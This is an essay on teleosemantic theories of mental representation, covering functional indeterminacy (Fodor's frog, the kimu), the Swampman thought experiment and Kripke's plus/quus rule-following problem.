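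Her example is the octopus, which changes its skin to match its surroundings. The mechanism that does this has the direct function of producing camouflage, because past mechanisms of this type did so. The pattern it produces has the derived function of camouflaging the octopus. On a particular occasion, the pattern also has an adapted derived function, which is to hide the octopus against that particular stretch of seabed. If the seabed is covered with bottle tops, the pattern has the function of matching bottle tops, even if no octopus has ever had to match such a background or displayed such a pattern before. The pattern fails if it makes the octopus stand out.

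The waggle dance works in the same way. The dancing mechanism has the direct function of sending bees to nectar, and a dance that no bee has performed before has the adapted function of sending them to a particular patch of clover. For thoughts, the new functions come from learning. Millikan proposes that people have innate mechanisms for learning to recognise various kinds of thing, such as faces and species of animal. When one of these mechanisms starts learning a particular face, it acquires the purpose of recognising that person. The resulting concept refers to whatever the mechanism has acquired the purpose of recognising.

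This is the most direct answer to the question about Joan. As a child she learned to recognise cats, using a mechanism with a long history of learning to recognise kinds of animal. Her concept therefore has the function of identifying cats, even when a fox sets it off at dusk. In Millikan's view, her beliefs about cats don't affect what the concept refers to, so she could be wrong about most of their habits and still be thinking about cats. The answer assumes that her learning had settled on cats alone. If she had practised on both cats and small foxes, and nobody had ever corrected her, it would be much less clear which kind of animal the mechanism was supposed to recognise.

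Desires and plans can also have derived functions. Millikan claims that explicit intentions have proper functions that coincide with their contents. On this view, John's intention has the function of getting a phone under a magnolia, even though no one has formed that intention before. It has this function because John formed it with a capacity for planning whose products normally work by bringing about what they specify. Millikan's account therefore requires a history only for the capacity, whereas Papineau's original formula required one for that type of desire.

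In 1992, Christopher Peacocke argued that teleological theories might work for contents that affect fitness, such as food, shelter and mates, but not for contents that could not have affected it, or not in a suitably selective way. Some of the things people think about do not exist or lie in the future, so they have never had any effects. Quarks have effects, but they are everywhere, so selection never had an occasion to favour creatures that responded when quarks were present and not when they were absent.

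Derived functions are less help in explaining the concept of a quark than the concept of a cat. A child's mechanism for learning about animals can come to pick out cats because the child meets some animals that are cats and others that aren't. Nobody has a mechanism with a history of picking out subatomic particles. A physicist presumably acquires the concept of a quark through language, inference and mathematics, and a defender of teleosemantics would need to show that these capacities have functions precise enough to make the concept refer to quarks. Rival naturalistic theories also lack a clear account of how we think about quarks, democracy or even carburettors, so this gap is no reason to prefer them. But teleosemantics may have a special difficulty with the many truths that have never benefited anybody, because its account of content begins with benefits.

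*The Teleological Theory of Representation* gives a partial answer. A belief about the distant past or the far reaches of the universe may never affect what anyone does, but its truth condition is still the condition that would guarantee success if someone acted on it. This extends the theory to idle beliefs about the natural world, provided the concepts in them have acquired their contents elsewhere. The theory does not obviously extend to moral or mathematical beliefs, because it is unclear in what sense the truth of a theorem could cause an action to succeed, and Papineau leaves those beliefs for separate treatment.

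## Which selected effect sets the standard

A teleosemantic theory derives the content of a state from a function, so if the function is unclear, it is also unclear what would make the state false. Two candidate functions may supply two correctness conditions, and a state can meet one while failing the other. Philosophers call this the problem of functional indeterminacy. It is one of the objections to teleosemantics that critics have pressed hardest, mostly with examples of very simple animals.

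### Bacteria, frogs and antelopes

Some marine bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into sediment where there is hardly any oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die. Dretske introduced the case in 1986 while looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and then saw that it was ambiguous. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, the bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings. But if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have made no mistake, since the bar magnet really did change that direction. Selection seems to have favoured both, because the bacteria reached the sediment by following the field.

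Jerry Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. F is the state that makes it snap. The table gives three candidates for the content of F and shows, for each one, whether F would be true or an error if each of three things set it off.

| If F means that there is a … | Fly | Lead pellet | Looming hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| small dark moving thing | true | true | error |
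| fly | true | error | error |
| piece of frog food | true | error | error |

Healthy frogs do not snap at looming hands, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs. That is an error under all three contents. Every healthy frog snaps at the pellet, and whether that is an error depends on which content we assign. The last two rows match only because the table omits stimuli that would separate them, such as a poisonous fly or an edible beetle.

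Fodor asks us to assume that, where frogs evolved, something was a fly if and only if it was a small dark moving thing. A frog that snapped at a fly was therefore also snapping at a small dark moving thing, with the same benefit, so it seems equally right to say that selection favoured detecting flies or that it favoured detecting small dark moving things.

The problem does not depend on a perfect match. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows this by writing out what a detector contributes to fitness. For any property G that it might be detecting, the contribution is

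P(on, G)·w(on, G) + P(off, G)·w(off, G) + P(on, not G)·w(on, not G) + P(off, not G)·w(off, not G),

where P is the probability of each combination and w is its average effect on fitness. Changing G changes which episodes count as hits and which as false alarms, but the total stays the same, because the episodes are the same. Suppose that out of every 100 snaps, 90 catch flies worth 10 units each and 10 catch windblown seeds that cost 1 unit each. Described as a fly detector, the mechanism has 90 hits worth 10 and 10 false alarms that cost 1. Described as a detector of small dark moving things, it has 100 hits worth 8.9 on average. The total is 890 either way, and selection depends on the total.

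In Neander's 1995 example, the indeterminacy has a different source. In a population of antelopes, a change in the shape of haemoglobin increases oxygen uptake. This lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Because they eat better, they are healthier and escape more predators, so they leave more offspring. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all these effects, so each has some claim to be its function.

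A chain like this matters more when the trait is a detector. Frogs benefited from F because it responded to small dark moving things, which helped them catch those things, get nourishment and reproduce. The fly's appearance matters at the first step and its nutritional value at the third. Neander calls contents from the start of the chain low and those from further along high. Martínez observes that a low content makes a state more likely to be true, while a high one makes its being true more valuable. In the invented case, if F means *small dark moving thing*, it is true 100 times out of 100 and being true is worth 8.9 units. If it means *fly*, it is true 90 times and being true is worth 10. The history of selection doesn't determine whether to maximise how often F is true or how much its being true is worth.

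### Does selection distinguish flies from specks?

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, turns the frog into an argument against explaining traits by natural selection at all. It begins with a difference between "select" and "select for". If a process selects flies and the flies are all "ambient black nuisances", it selects ambient black nuisances. "Select for" does not work this way. Granny grows zinnias for market and keeps the ones that sell best. These also happen to have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and not for roots. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

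1. To claim that selection favoured frogs for catching flies, as opposed to black specks, is to claim something about what would have happened if flies and specks had come apart.
2. Something has to make that claim true. It could be the intentions of whoever is selecting, or a general law about which traits win.
3. Granny has intentions, but natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait wins depends on everything else. Being green helps an animal hide only if its background is green too.
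5. So there is no fact about which of two traits selection favoured, if the two always occur together.

The usual reply appeals to a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in 1984 using a child's toy. The toy is a cylinder with three levels, and the holes between the levels get smaller towards the bottom. It contains small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones. If you shake it, the red balls end up at the bottom because of their size, not their colour. A small green ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large red one would not. So there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls, but selection *for* smallness only.

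Fodor discusses a similar example, a filter that sorts pebbles, and agrees that it sorts for shape. He says the filter's structure makes this true, without any law of selection. He adds that the filter is a poor model of natural selection, since it would work the same way on a single pebble, without any competition. But with this reply he gives up the second step of his argument. If the structure of a filter can settle what would have happened, without a mind or a general law, then perhaps the workings of frogs, flies and ponds can too. A heart that pumped silently, for instance, would have done just as well, even though all real hearts thump. Fodor does not explain why competition should make a difference.

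Sober's distinction therefore seems good enough to defend selected functions against Fodor's objection. That doesn't settle whether it can determine what F means, though many teleosemanticists have assumed that it can. They reason that if small dark things had not been flies, frogs would never have evolved to snap at them, whereas if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to snap at red triangles. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) notes that Kim Sterelny concluded from this reasoning that F means *fly*, while Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that it means *food*. They argued that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was.

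Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that the same reasoning would make F mean *fitness-enhancing thing*, because if food had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. Every other representation in nature would then mean the same. Goode and Griffiths blamed a misuse of Sober's test, which they thought could compare only properties at the same level of explanation. You can use it to ask whether selection favoured the polar bear's coat for being warm or for being heavy, but not whether selection favoured the coat for being warm or for increasing fitness, because being warm is how the coat increased fitness. They concluded that all the candidate contents are acceptable, each in a different branch of biology. Neuroanatomists can say that the frog detects moving dots, and ecologists can say that it detects flies.

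Artiga thinks this is also a misuse. Sober's test breaks down for red and coloured, because nothing can be red without being coloured. But a coat could be warm without improving fitness, and a fly might not be food, so we can compare these properties. If the content of F depended on which biologist was asking, it would depend on somebody's interests, and teleosemantics was supposed to explain content without appealing to interests.

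Artiga's own diagnosis is that the test changes one property of the ball and keeps the outcome fixed. A small ball reaches the bottom whatever its colour. You can't do this with any of the candidate properties in the frog's case, because frogs with this detector would have starved if flies had been pale or had contained no nourishment. The reasoning about red triangles avoids this problem by changing the frog as well as the fly, but then the answer depends on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies nourish frogs because they contain a certain protein. If flies had lacked it, whether frogs would have evolved to catch other animals that contain it depends on whether those animals are poisonous or too quick to catch. It is hard to believe that another animal's speed, in circumstances that never arose, helps determine what a frog's brain state means now.

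The objection seems right. Sober's distinction separates the causes of a trait's success from things that merely accompanied them, but a fly's appearance and its food value were both causes. A theory of content needs a further principle for choosing between them.

### Choosing a link in the chain

Millikan determines what F means by looking at its consumer, the mechanisms that act on it. They can feed the frog in the Normal way only if there is food there, so F means *frog food*. On this account, F represents the distant cause rather than the near ones, because light and patterns on the retina don't feed frogs. It also implies that the bacteria misrepresent where the oxygen is when they follow the bar magnet.

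The drawback, as with the beavers and the patient wolf, is that a consumer's success depends on many conditions. Neander's example is the male hoverfly, which chases females. A chase contributed to later generations only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay her eggs, so a male seems to misrepresent something whenever he chases an infertile female. Millikan again appeals to the producer's limits, saying that a male has no information about fertility.

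Martínez argues that the male hoverfly does have information about fertile females, in any ordinary sense of information. If a female is nearby 10 per cent of the time, but 50 per cent of the time when the male's detector fires, and 80 per cent of females are fertile, then the firing raises the chance that a fertile female is nearby from 8 to 40 per cent. This holds even though the male can't tell fertile females from infertile ones. Millikan rightly points out that once we know a female is there, the firing does not make it any more likely that she is fertile. But in the frog's case, once we know that a small dark moving thing is there, F does not make it any more likely that the thing is food. If Millikan applied her test consistently, she would have to remove food from the frog's content as well as fertility from the hoverfly's, and would end up agreeing with Neander.

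Papineau has tried another way to limit the high contents. He says that F represents only what the consumer needs in order to do its own job, which he takes to be catching flying insects. But it is unclear why the job is not to catch flying insects that aren't poisonous, given that no other part of the frog checks for poison.

For Neander, content depends on what the senses respond to. Frogs' eyes have never responded to nutritional value, or to whether something is a fly, so F means roughly *small dark moving thing*. By the same reasoning, lack of oxygen has never turned a magnetosome, so if the bacteria make a mistake at all, it is about magnetic fields. These contents fit the way scientists usually explain vision, in which an animal has to register an object's surface features before it can represent anything deeper about it.

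On this view, the frog makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet. Neander thinks this is correct, because the frog's visual system is doing exactly what it evolved to do. People often go wrong without malfunctioning because they draw inferences, and a sensible inference can have a false conclusion, whereas frogs' reactions to small dark things are presumably hard-wired. Still, a content that is true of pellets does little to explain why snapping was worthwhile.

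Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that F means *small dark moving frog food*. This includes both the properties that frogs can detect and the ones that benefit them, and it implies that F misrepresents the pellet. But if the content includes every property that contributed to success, it should also include "not poisonous", "close enough to reach" and so on, with no obvious place to stop. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that such a list makes F's content determinate only by making it implausible.

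Martínez also begins with all the candidate properties but asks why they go together. Flies reproduce, and their offspring are again small, dark, nutritious and, with luck, not poisonous. Some philosophers think that a natural kind just is a cluster of properties that some process of this sort keeps together. Martínez therefore proposes the following procedure:

- Take a few of the properties that explain why the detector evolved, including at least one that the animal could detect and one that was useful to it.
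- Find the processes that keep those properties together, and choose the most specialised one, which here is the reproduction of flies.
- The content is the kind whose members have all the properties that this process keeps together.

F then means *fly*, whichever of the properties we start from. This is the most ingenious solution, and it gives the answer most people would give before reading any philosophy. But it works best if we pretend that frogs eat only flies. Leopard frogs have a more varied diet, and no single process of reproduction is responsible for everything they eat. Artiga adds two more objections. The patterns that flies cast on the retina also occur together with the other properties, and the procedure has no clear way to exclude them. Animals also seem to represent things that may not be clusters of this kind, such as the colour red.

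Artiga's alternative keeps Millikan's appeal to consumers, to exclude the retina, and then selects, from the remaining properties, the one that best explains why the others occur together. Cystic fibrosis explains why a patient has inflamed lungs and is also infertile, though neither symptom explains the other. In the same way, being a mosquito explains why a dragonfly's prey is both small and nutritious. The proposal does not require natural kinds, only an objective fact about which explanation is best, but philosophers disagree about that too.

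All these theories can exclude contents such as *fly or lead pellet*, because catching a pellet never helped any frog's ancestors. Most can also exclude the retina, though critics doubt that Neander's way of doing so works. But to pick out a single content from the chain, they must each add a principle that doesn't follow from the history of selection, and they add different ones.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski imagined a species in 1992 to show that Millikan had chosen the wrong principle. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

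On Neander's theory, B means that something is red. On Millikan's, B means that there are no snorf there, because their absence is what made climbing the hill beneficial. Yet the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one standing in front of them. In Pietroski's example, if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

Millikan accepts the implication. She thinks B represents something like *fewer snorf this way*, and that we should not confuse what a state represents with what causes it. If a state could represent only what causes it, a tortoise could not represent that there is food in a certain direction, since nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that contents are supposed to make sense of behaviour, and avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

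Both theories predict that the kimu will walk up to the flag, so it does not refute Millikan directly. On Millikan's theory they do so because B is false, while on Neander's B is true and the kimu are unlucky. But snorf play no part in explaining what any kimu does on a particular morning, and this counts against Millikan. If you move the red things, the kimu move too, but if you move the snorf, they take no notice. The snorf explain only why there are kimu with this mechanism. Price's argument is also weak, since wanting to see something red is a good reason to climb a hill if you enjoy seeing red things.

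Neander's theory gives the better account of what the kimu see, but it covers only perception, so it leaves open what they want. On Papineau's account, a desire is for whatever result it was selected for producing, so the desire that sends the kimu uphill is apparently a desire to get away from snorf. It would be odd if the kimu saw red and climbed towards it out of a desire to avoid animals they know nothing about.

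### Accepting more than one content

Some philosophers think the search for a single content is a mistake. In 1995, Daniel Dennett held that the indeterminacy in cases like the frog's does no harm. Bergman (2021) argues for this at length in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*. People who have thought about the frog for decades still disagree about what F means, and even about which answer a good theory should give. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that F has several contents, each corresponding to a condition that contributed to the frogs' success, and that the dispute is only over which of them should be called the content of F.

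This indeterminacy is tolerable because F has a limited range of candidate contents. Bergman compares F to a vague word such as "bald", which is useful even though it has no sharp boundary. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), he concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but he still thinks that F can have several contents, each of which sets its own standard. F can then be correct to a degree, and in some respects but not others. When a frog snaps at a pellet, F is right in one respect, since something small and dark is there, and wrong in another, since the pellet isn't food.

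On this view, the rows of the table can differ about the pellet without any of them being wrong. But we usually think of truth as all or nothing. Bergman suggests that a representation can be more or less correct without being more or less true. That may be acceptable for frogs, but it would be much harder to accept for Joan, who saw a fox and believed there was a cat. We want to say that she was wrong, not just wrong in one respect.

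Bergman tries to protect human beliefs by appealing to how many connections they have. A frog might learn to ignore specks that come just after the pop of an air gun. If F meant *small dark moving thing*, the frog would now miss things it used to represent correctly, so learning would have made it worse at its task. It is more natural to say that it has become better at recognising food. So the capacity to learn new signs counts against low contents. Having many uses for a state counts against overly specific high contents, because no single action fixes what must be true for the state to be useful.

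Joan's belief has both features. She can tell that a cat is there from its shape, its miaow or a neighbour's report, and she can learn other signs. She may respond by putting out milk or by shutting her hamster away. Both responses normally make sense if there is a cat.

The argument is plausible, but it leaves out the many states of the human brain that are more like the frog's. The early stages of vision, for instance, allow less learning and guide fewer kinds of action. Artiga objects that cognitive scientists assign definite contents to such states, and that a theory that can't do so conflicts with a successful science. The case for beliefs also has a gap, because the frog's learning might change what F means from one list of stimuli to another, as Peter Schulte has suggested. If so, learning would not show that F had been about food all along, and Joan's ability to learn new signs of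 cats would not show that her belief had always been about cats.

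## Minds without a history of selection

Teleosemanticists disagree about which link in the frog's chain fixes what its state means, but they all assume that the frog's detector and Joan's concept of a cat would not be about anything without their pasts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past.

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy papers. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes, because he never learned any words, and that he would need time to acquire the causal history that thoughts require. Davidson was not a teleosemanticist,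 but Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984 and denied it thoughts because it had no evolutionary history.

Standard teleosemantics leads to this conclusion as follows:

1. A thought is true or false only if it has a correctness condition.
2. A state has a correctness condition only if it, or a mechanism that makes or uses it, has a suitable function.
3. An item has such a function only if it has the right history of selection, learning or the like, or derives its function from something that has.
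4. When Swampman forms, nothing in him has such a history, and nobody designed him or copied him from Davidson.
5. So nothing in him has a function.
6. So none of his states has a correctness condition, and he thinks nothing true or false.

The fourth premise is part of the story, and the first is close to a definition. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore deny either that content depends on function or that function depends on history.

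Suppose the lightning had copied Joan instead, and the copy saw a small fox at dusk and put out milk. Joan would be making a mistake if she did this, but the copy would be neither mistaken nor right. If its heart stopped, that wouldn't be a malfunction either. Some theories allow learning to confer functions, so on those theories a few of the copy's thoughts would soon have content. Millikan is stricter and holds that evolutionary history has to determine how learning fixes what a thought refers to.

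### Is the intuition wrong?

Millikan and Neander argue that Swampman would have no beliefs, although most people feel that he would. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but such water was impossible because water is H₂O. Similarly, they hold that Swampman could exist but couldn't have beliefs. Biology already has kinds that depend on history. For example, an animal that looks exactly like a dog's puppy is not that dog's offspring unless the dog is its parent.

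Neander also explains why the intuition is so strong. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye exists without some process that shaped it, so we get used to inferring functions from the appearance of design. This habit works well in ordinary cases but misleads us in invented ones like this. Dretske tried to encourage the opposite intuition by imagining a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota. He thought the duplicate's fuel gauge would not represent the fuel level, because it would not have the function of indicating that level. Not everyone will agree, since a driver could rely on the gauge straight away.

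Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) argues that history matters to psychology. Sciences study what Millikan calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about most of them by examining a few. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs inherit copied genes and selection removes many harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner structure, and you could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. You and Davidson belong to another real kind, the human species. But no real kind narrower than *physical object* includes both you and Swampman. He probably salivates as you do, but only because the story makes him like Davidson. Millikan concludes that human psychology does not apply to him.

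It is hard to explain how Swampman could be mistaken if his thoughts are about whatever he is disposed to respond to. Suppose he sees Elise in the garden and takes her for her sister, Davidson's wife. His actual encounters can't show that this was a mistake, since it is one of them. We would have to consider how he would respond in other circumstances, and Millikan asks which ones count. For example, she asks whether we can give him glasses or an electron microscope, or test whether he is thinking of rabbits by putting him among mechanical ones at Disneyland. We can't just limit the test to normal conditions, because that means conditions normal for some group or for some past training, and Swampman has neither. Causal theories had the same trouble with normal conditions, and this is the best argument for bringing in history.

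But denying that Swampman has beliefs creates a moral problem. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau recalls a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought of replying that they might still be conscious. But people who eat meat generally accept that cows and pigs are conscious, and think it worse to kill humans because humans have plans and relationships. Swamppeople could have neither if they had no contentful states.

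David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson made a similar point in 1997 with a thought experiment about a brain implant. Surgeons plan to replace a patient's damaged tissue with a silicon device, but they accidentally use a perfect replica of it that formed by chance in the laboratory overnight. If the replica restores everything the patient's beliefs used to do, it would be absurd for the patient to complain about its history.

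Consciousness raises a further difficulty. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences depends only on their present physical state. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske denied that experience depends only on a person's present state, while Neander and Papineau hold that a creature can be conscious without representing anything.

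Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but the present structure of someone's brain, which Swampman shares, explains how their mental states behave now. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but this does not make it water. Similarly, the fact that all actual representations have histories of selection does not show that those histories make them representations.

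In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, Papineau (2022) replies that the nature of a kind explains why certain properties go together across its members, but need not explain how each member comes to have them. Animals that represent things tend to recognise the same object from varied stimuli, process information in stages and adjust their responses by conditioning. Such systems have evolved separately many times, and they share these features because similar selective pressures shaped them. Papineau compares them to aerial insectivores such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, which share features because they all evolved to catch insects in flight.

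This explains the pattern well, but it is less clear that it tells us what representation is. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless such pressures have shaped it. On this view, a copy of a swallow made by lightning would not be an aerial insectivore, even if it lived by catching flies. That is about as hard to believe as the original claim about Swampman.

### Is the case irrelevant?

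In 2001 Papineau defended teleosemantics without denying that Swampman would have beliefs. On his account, we pick out beliefs and desires by their roles, which include what typically causes them and what they typically make people do. Teleosemantics adds that, in the actual world, the states that fill these roles have histories of selection. An imaginary case in which something else fills them is no evidence against this. Similarly, an imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water and quenched thirst just as safely would be no evidence against the claim that water is H2O.

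This also answers Sundt-Ohlsen. Papineau says that we care, morally and otherwise, about whether something fills the role, so it would be wrong to eat Swamppeople. He admits that, while chemists could dismiss a few odd samples of water for the sake of a simpler theory, teleosemantics would be false if there were plenty of actual Swamppeople.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been plenty of creatures similar to Swampman in the relevant way. Suppose that a mutation gives an animal a new inner state, which occurs when a snake is near and makes the animal flee. The animal lives longer than its rivals and has many offspring, which inherit the state. According to teleosemantics, the state can represent snakes in the offspring because it has a short history of selection, but it represents nothing in their mother, although she flees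 from snakes exactly as they do. The gradual pace of evolution doesn't remove the problem, because some animal had to be the first with even the slightest version of the state. The same goes for every other type of representation that evolved.

Peters is right that the problem does not depend on fictional cases. But a teleosemanticist can treat the mother's state like the stripes of the first striped zebra, which may have deterred flies before that was their function. Anyone who accepts the historical theory of function already accepts that a trait can have an effect before that effect is its function, and Peters notes that the argument extends to functions in general.

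Graham Macdonald raised a related worry in 1989. If the mother's state represents nothing, selection cannot have favoured it for representing snakes. The teleosemanticist can reply that selection favoured the state for making animals flee when snakes were near, and that the state represents snakes as a result. But then having content did not help the first animals that fled. That is awkward for Dretske and Michael Tye, who hold that conscious experience consists in having the right sort of content. On their view, the mother would feel nothing, even though she behaved just like offspring that felt something. Feeling pain, for instance, would apparently make no difference to whether an animal pulled away from something hot.

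Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy* (2002), object that Papineau's version of teleosemantics collapses into analytical functionalism, the view that by "belief" we just mean a state with a certain causal role. If Swampman would have beliefs because his states fill that role, then filling the role is enough for having beliefs. Selection would then explain only how some states on Earth came to fill it, which a functionalist could also accept.

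Papineau argues that history would still be worth knowing, just as you can better understand the quirks of a spinning wheel if you know it was made from a bicycle. That is true, but it makes history only a clue to how a mind works, whereas teleosemantics was supposed to explain what makes a belief false. Papineau's 2022 account avoids this problem by making selection part of what representation is, but it implies that Swampman, who has no history of selection, only seems to represent things.

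### Functions without a past

The remaining option is to keep the link between content and function but define function without reference to history. Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini have each developed such a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises both. To see whether these theories still allow for malfunction, suppose that lightning creates a copy of Joe, whose damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. On the historical theory, Joe's gland malfunctions but the copy's does not.

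Nanay's theory is modal: it concerns what would happen, not only what does. Roughly, a part of an organism has the function of doing X if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. Secreting melatonin would presumably help the copy, so its gland has that function and is malfunctioning. Nanay adds that a state that directly guides action represents that *p* if and only if its carrying the information that *p* would contribute to fitness. The copy can therefore have states with content, and make mistakes, from the moment it forms.

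Too many things would contribute to fitness. It would help Joe if his pineal gland destroyed tumours, but its failure to do so is not a malfunction. Likewise, it would help a frog if the state that makes it snap carried the information that there was a fly, that the fly wasn't poisonous and that no heron was watching. The rough formula seems to make all of this part of the state's content, so the frog would be wrong whenever it snapped while a heron was watching. A workable version has to limit which possibilities count. Artiga and Garson have both criticised Nanay's theory of function.

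For Piccinini, a function is a regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others, especially relatives. A sensory state has the content that *p* if its producer has the function of generating it so that it carries the information that *p*, and it can guide behaviour with respect to *p*. Joe's pineal gland malfunctions because it does not make the contribution to these goals that pineal glands regularly make.

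The implications for the copy are less clear. If the copy's gland counts as a pineal gland because it is built like one, it is malfunctioning, but we then need to know how much damage a gland can suffer before it is no longer built like one. If only descent makes something a pineal gland, the copy's gland isn't one, and the account depends on history again. Piccinini's theory already leaves some room for history, since the population in which a trait makes its regular contribution may extend into the past.

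### Thoughts that look optimised

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, proposes another way to credit Swampman with thoughts. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* starts from the idea that a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if a process such as natural selection shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised for accuracy because we can predict them by supposing that their purpose is to be accurate, much as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that the grandmaster wants to win.

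James Diacoumis objected that Swampman has not been through any process of optimisation. Describing him as if he had may be useful, but then his thoughts no longer get their content from an actual history, so the theory is no longer teleosemantics. Demski replied that this is probably right about how people have used the word, but that his main idea still holds.

He also admits that the structural view has an awkward consequence. Somewhere in the universe, particles of gas have probably drifted for a moment into the shape of "1+1=2". The pattern fits the facts, so on this view it means something. A commenter on the essay suggests requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman has and the gas lacks. That seems to exclude the gas, but the commenter concedes that, without a history, it may be unclear which consumer the state is for.

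The structural view also brings back the disjunction problem, since *cat or small fox at dusk* predicts the responses of Joan's copy better than *cat* does. Preferring *cat* because it is simpler would make simplicity the standard for what counts as a mistake, and it is not obvious why it should be.

### What history adds

In *What really lives in the swamp*, Richmond (2023) uses Swampman to test whether scientific explanations depend on selection. In the thought experiment, Davidson goes to one laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team of scientists knows which of them it has. Both teams could explain their subject's memory and sense of direction equally well in terms of representations. If explanations work just as well without a history of selection, they presumably don't rely on one.

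This argument is more persuasive about Swampman's abilities than about his mistakes. Suppose each subject sees a fox at dusk and says "cat". Both teams will record an error, but the team studying Swampman will do so because it takes him for a human being who learned English. His present dispositions alone could not show that he was wrong.

Davidson's past can help settle whether he is wrong to call something a cat, because he learned the word from people who used it for cats. History can therefore supply a standard that a creature's current dispositions may fail to meet. But using history this way also implies that two creatures can be alike in every brain cell and movement although only one of them can be wrong. To avoid that result, we would have to find the standard in something the two share, such as what would benefit them now, and explain why one benefit rather than another determines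 what a state means.

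## Whether a function says what ought to be done

If Joan's belief about the fox is wrong, it is tempting to add that she ought not to have it. Philosophers often call content "normative" for this sort of reason, and some argue that natural selection could never explain anything normative. But people use the word for at least three different claims:

- A state can be correct or incorrect. Joan's belief is incorrect because there is no cat.
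- An item can work properly or fail to. Joe's damaged pineal gland fails to secrete melatonin.
- Someone ought to do something. Perhaps Joan ought to look again before she puts out milk.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Joan's belief is incorrect even though her eyes are working properly. Joe's gland is failing, but it isn't incorrect about anything, and whether anyone ought to treat him depends on other things, such as whether he wants treatment. So selected functions might explain some of these claims and not others.

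### Plus and quus

The idea that a theory of meaning has to explain something normative comes mostly from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented the book's main argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", so philosophers usually attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

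x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If you meant that and want to go on using the word as before, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so your past answers can't show that you meant plus. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about you should make it false. Instructions you once gave yourself for adding can't settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret them too, along with any further instructions for interpreting them.

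One possible reply is that the fact is your disposition to answer 125, which you had before anyone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with this reply.

One objection to explaining meaning by dispositions is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for any human brain to handle, so your dispositions do not distinguish plus from a version of quus that differs from it only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although we can't get it there to find out. Paul Boghossian thinks the cases differ because the glass would be the same sort of object there, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add large enough numbers. With a brain that size you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean you have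 the potential to be world champion.

Another problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what he means by "plus", then he means a function that gives 28 for these numbers, and his answer is right. This is the same disjunction problem as in the fox example. Counting only the answers Smith would give after checking doesn't solve it, because people can also be disposed to "correct" a right answer to a wrong one.

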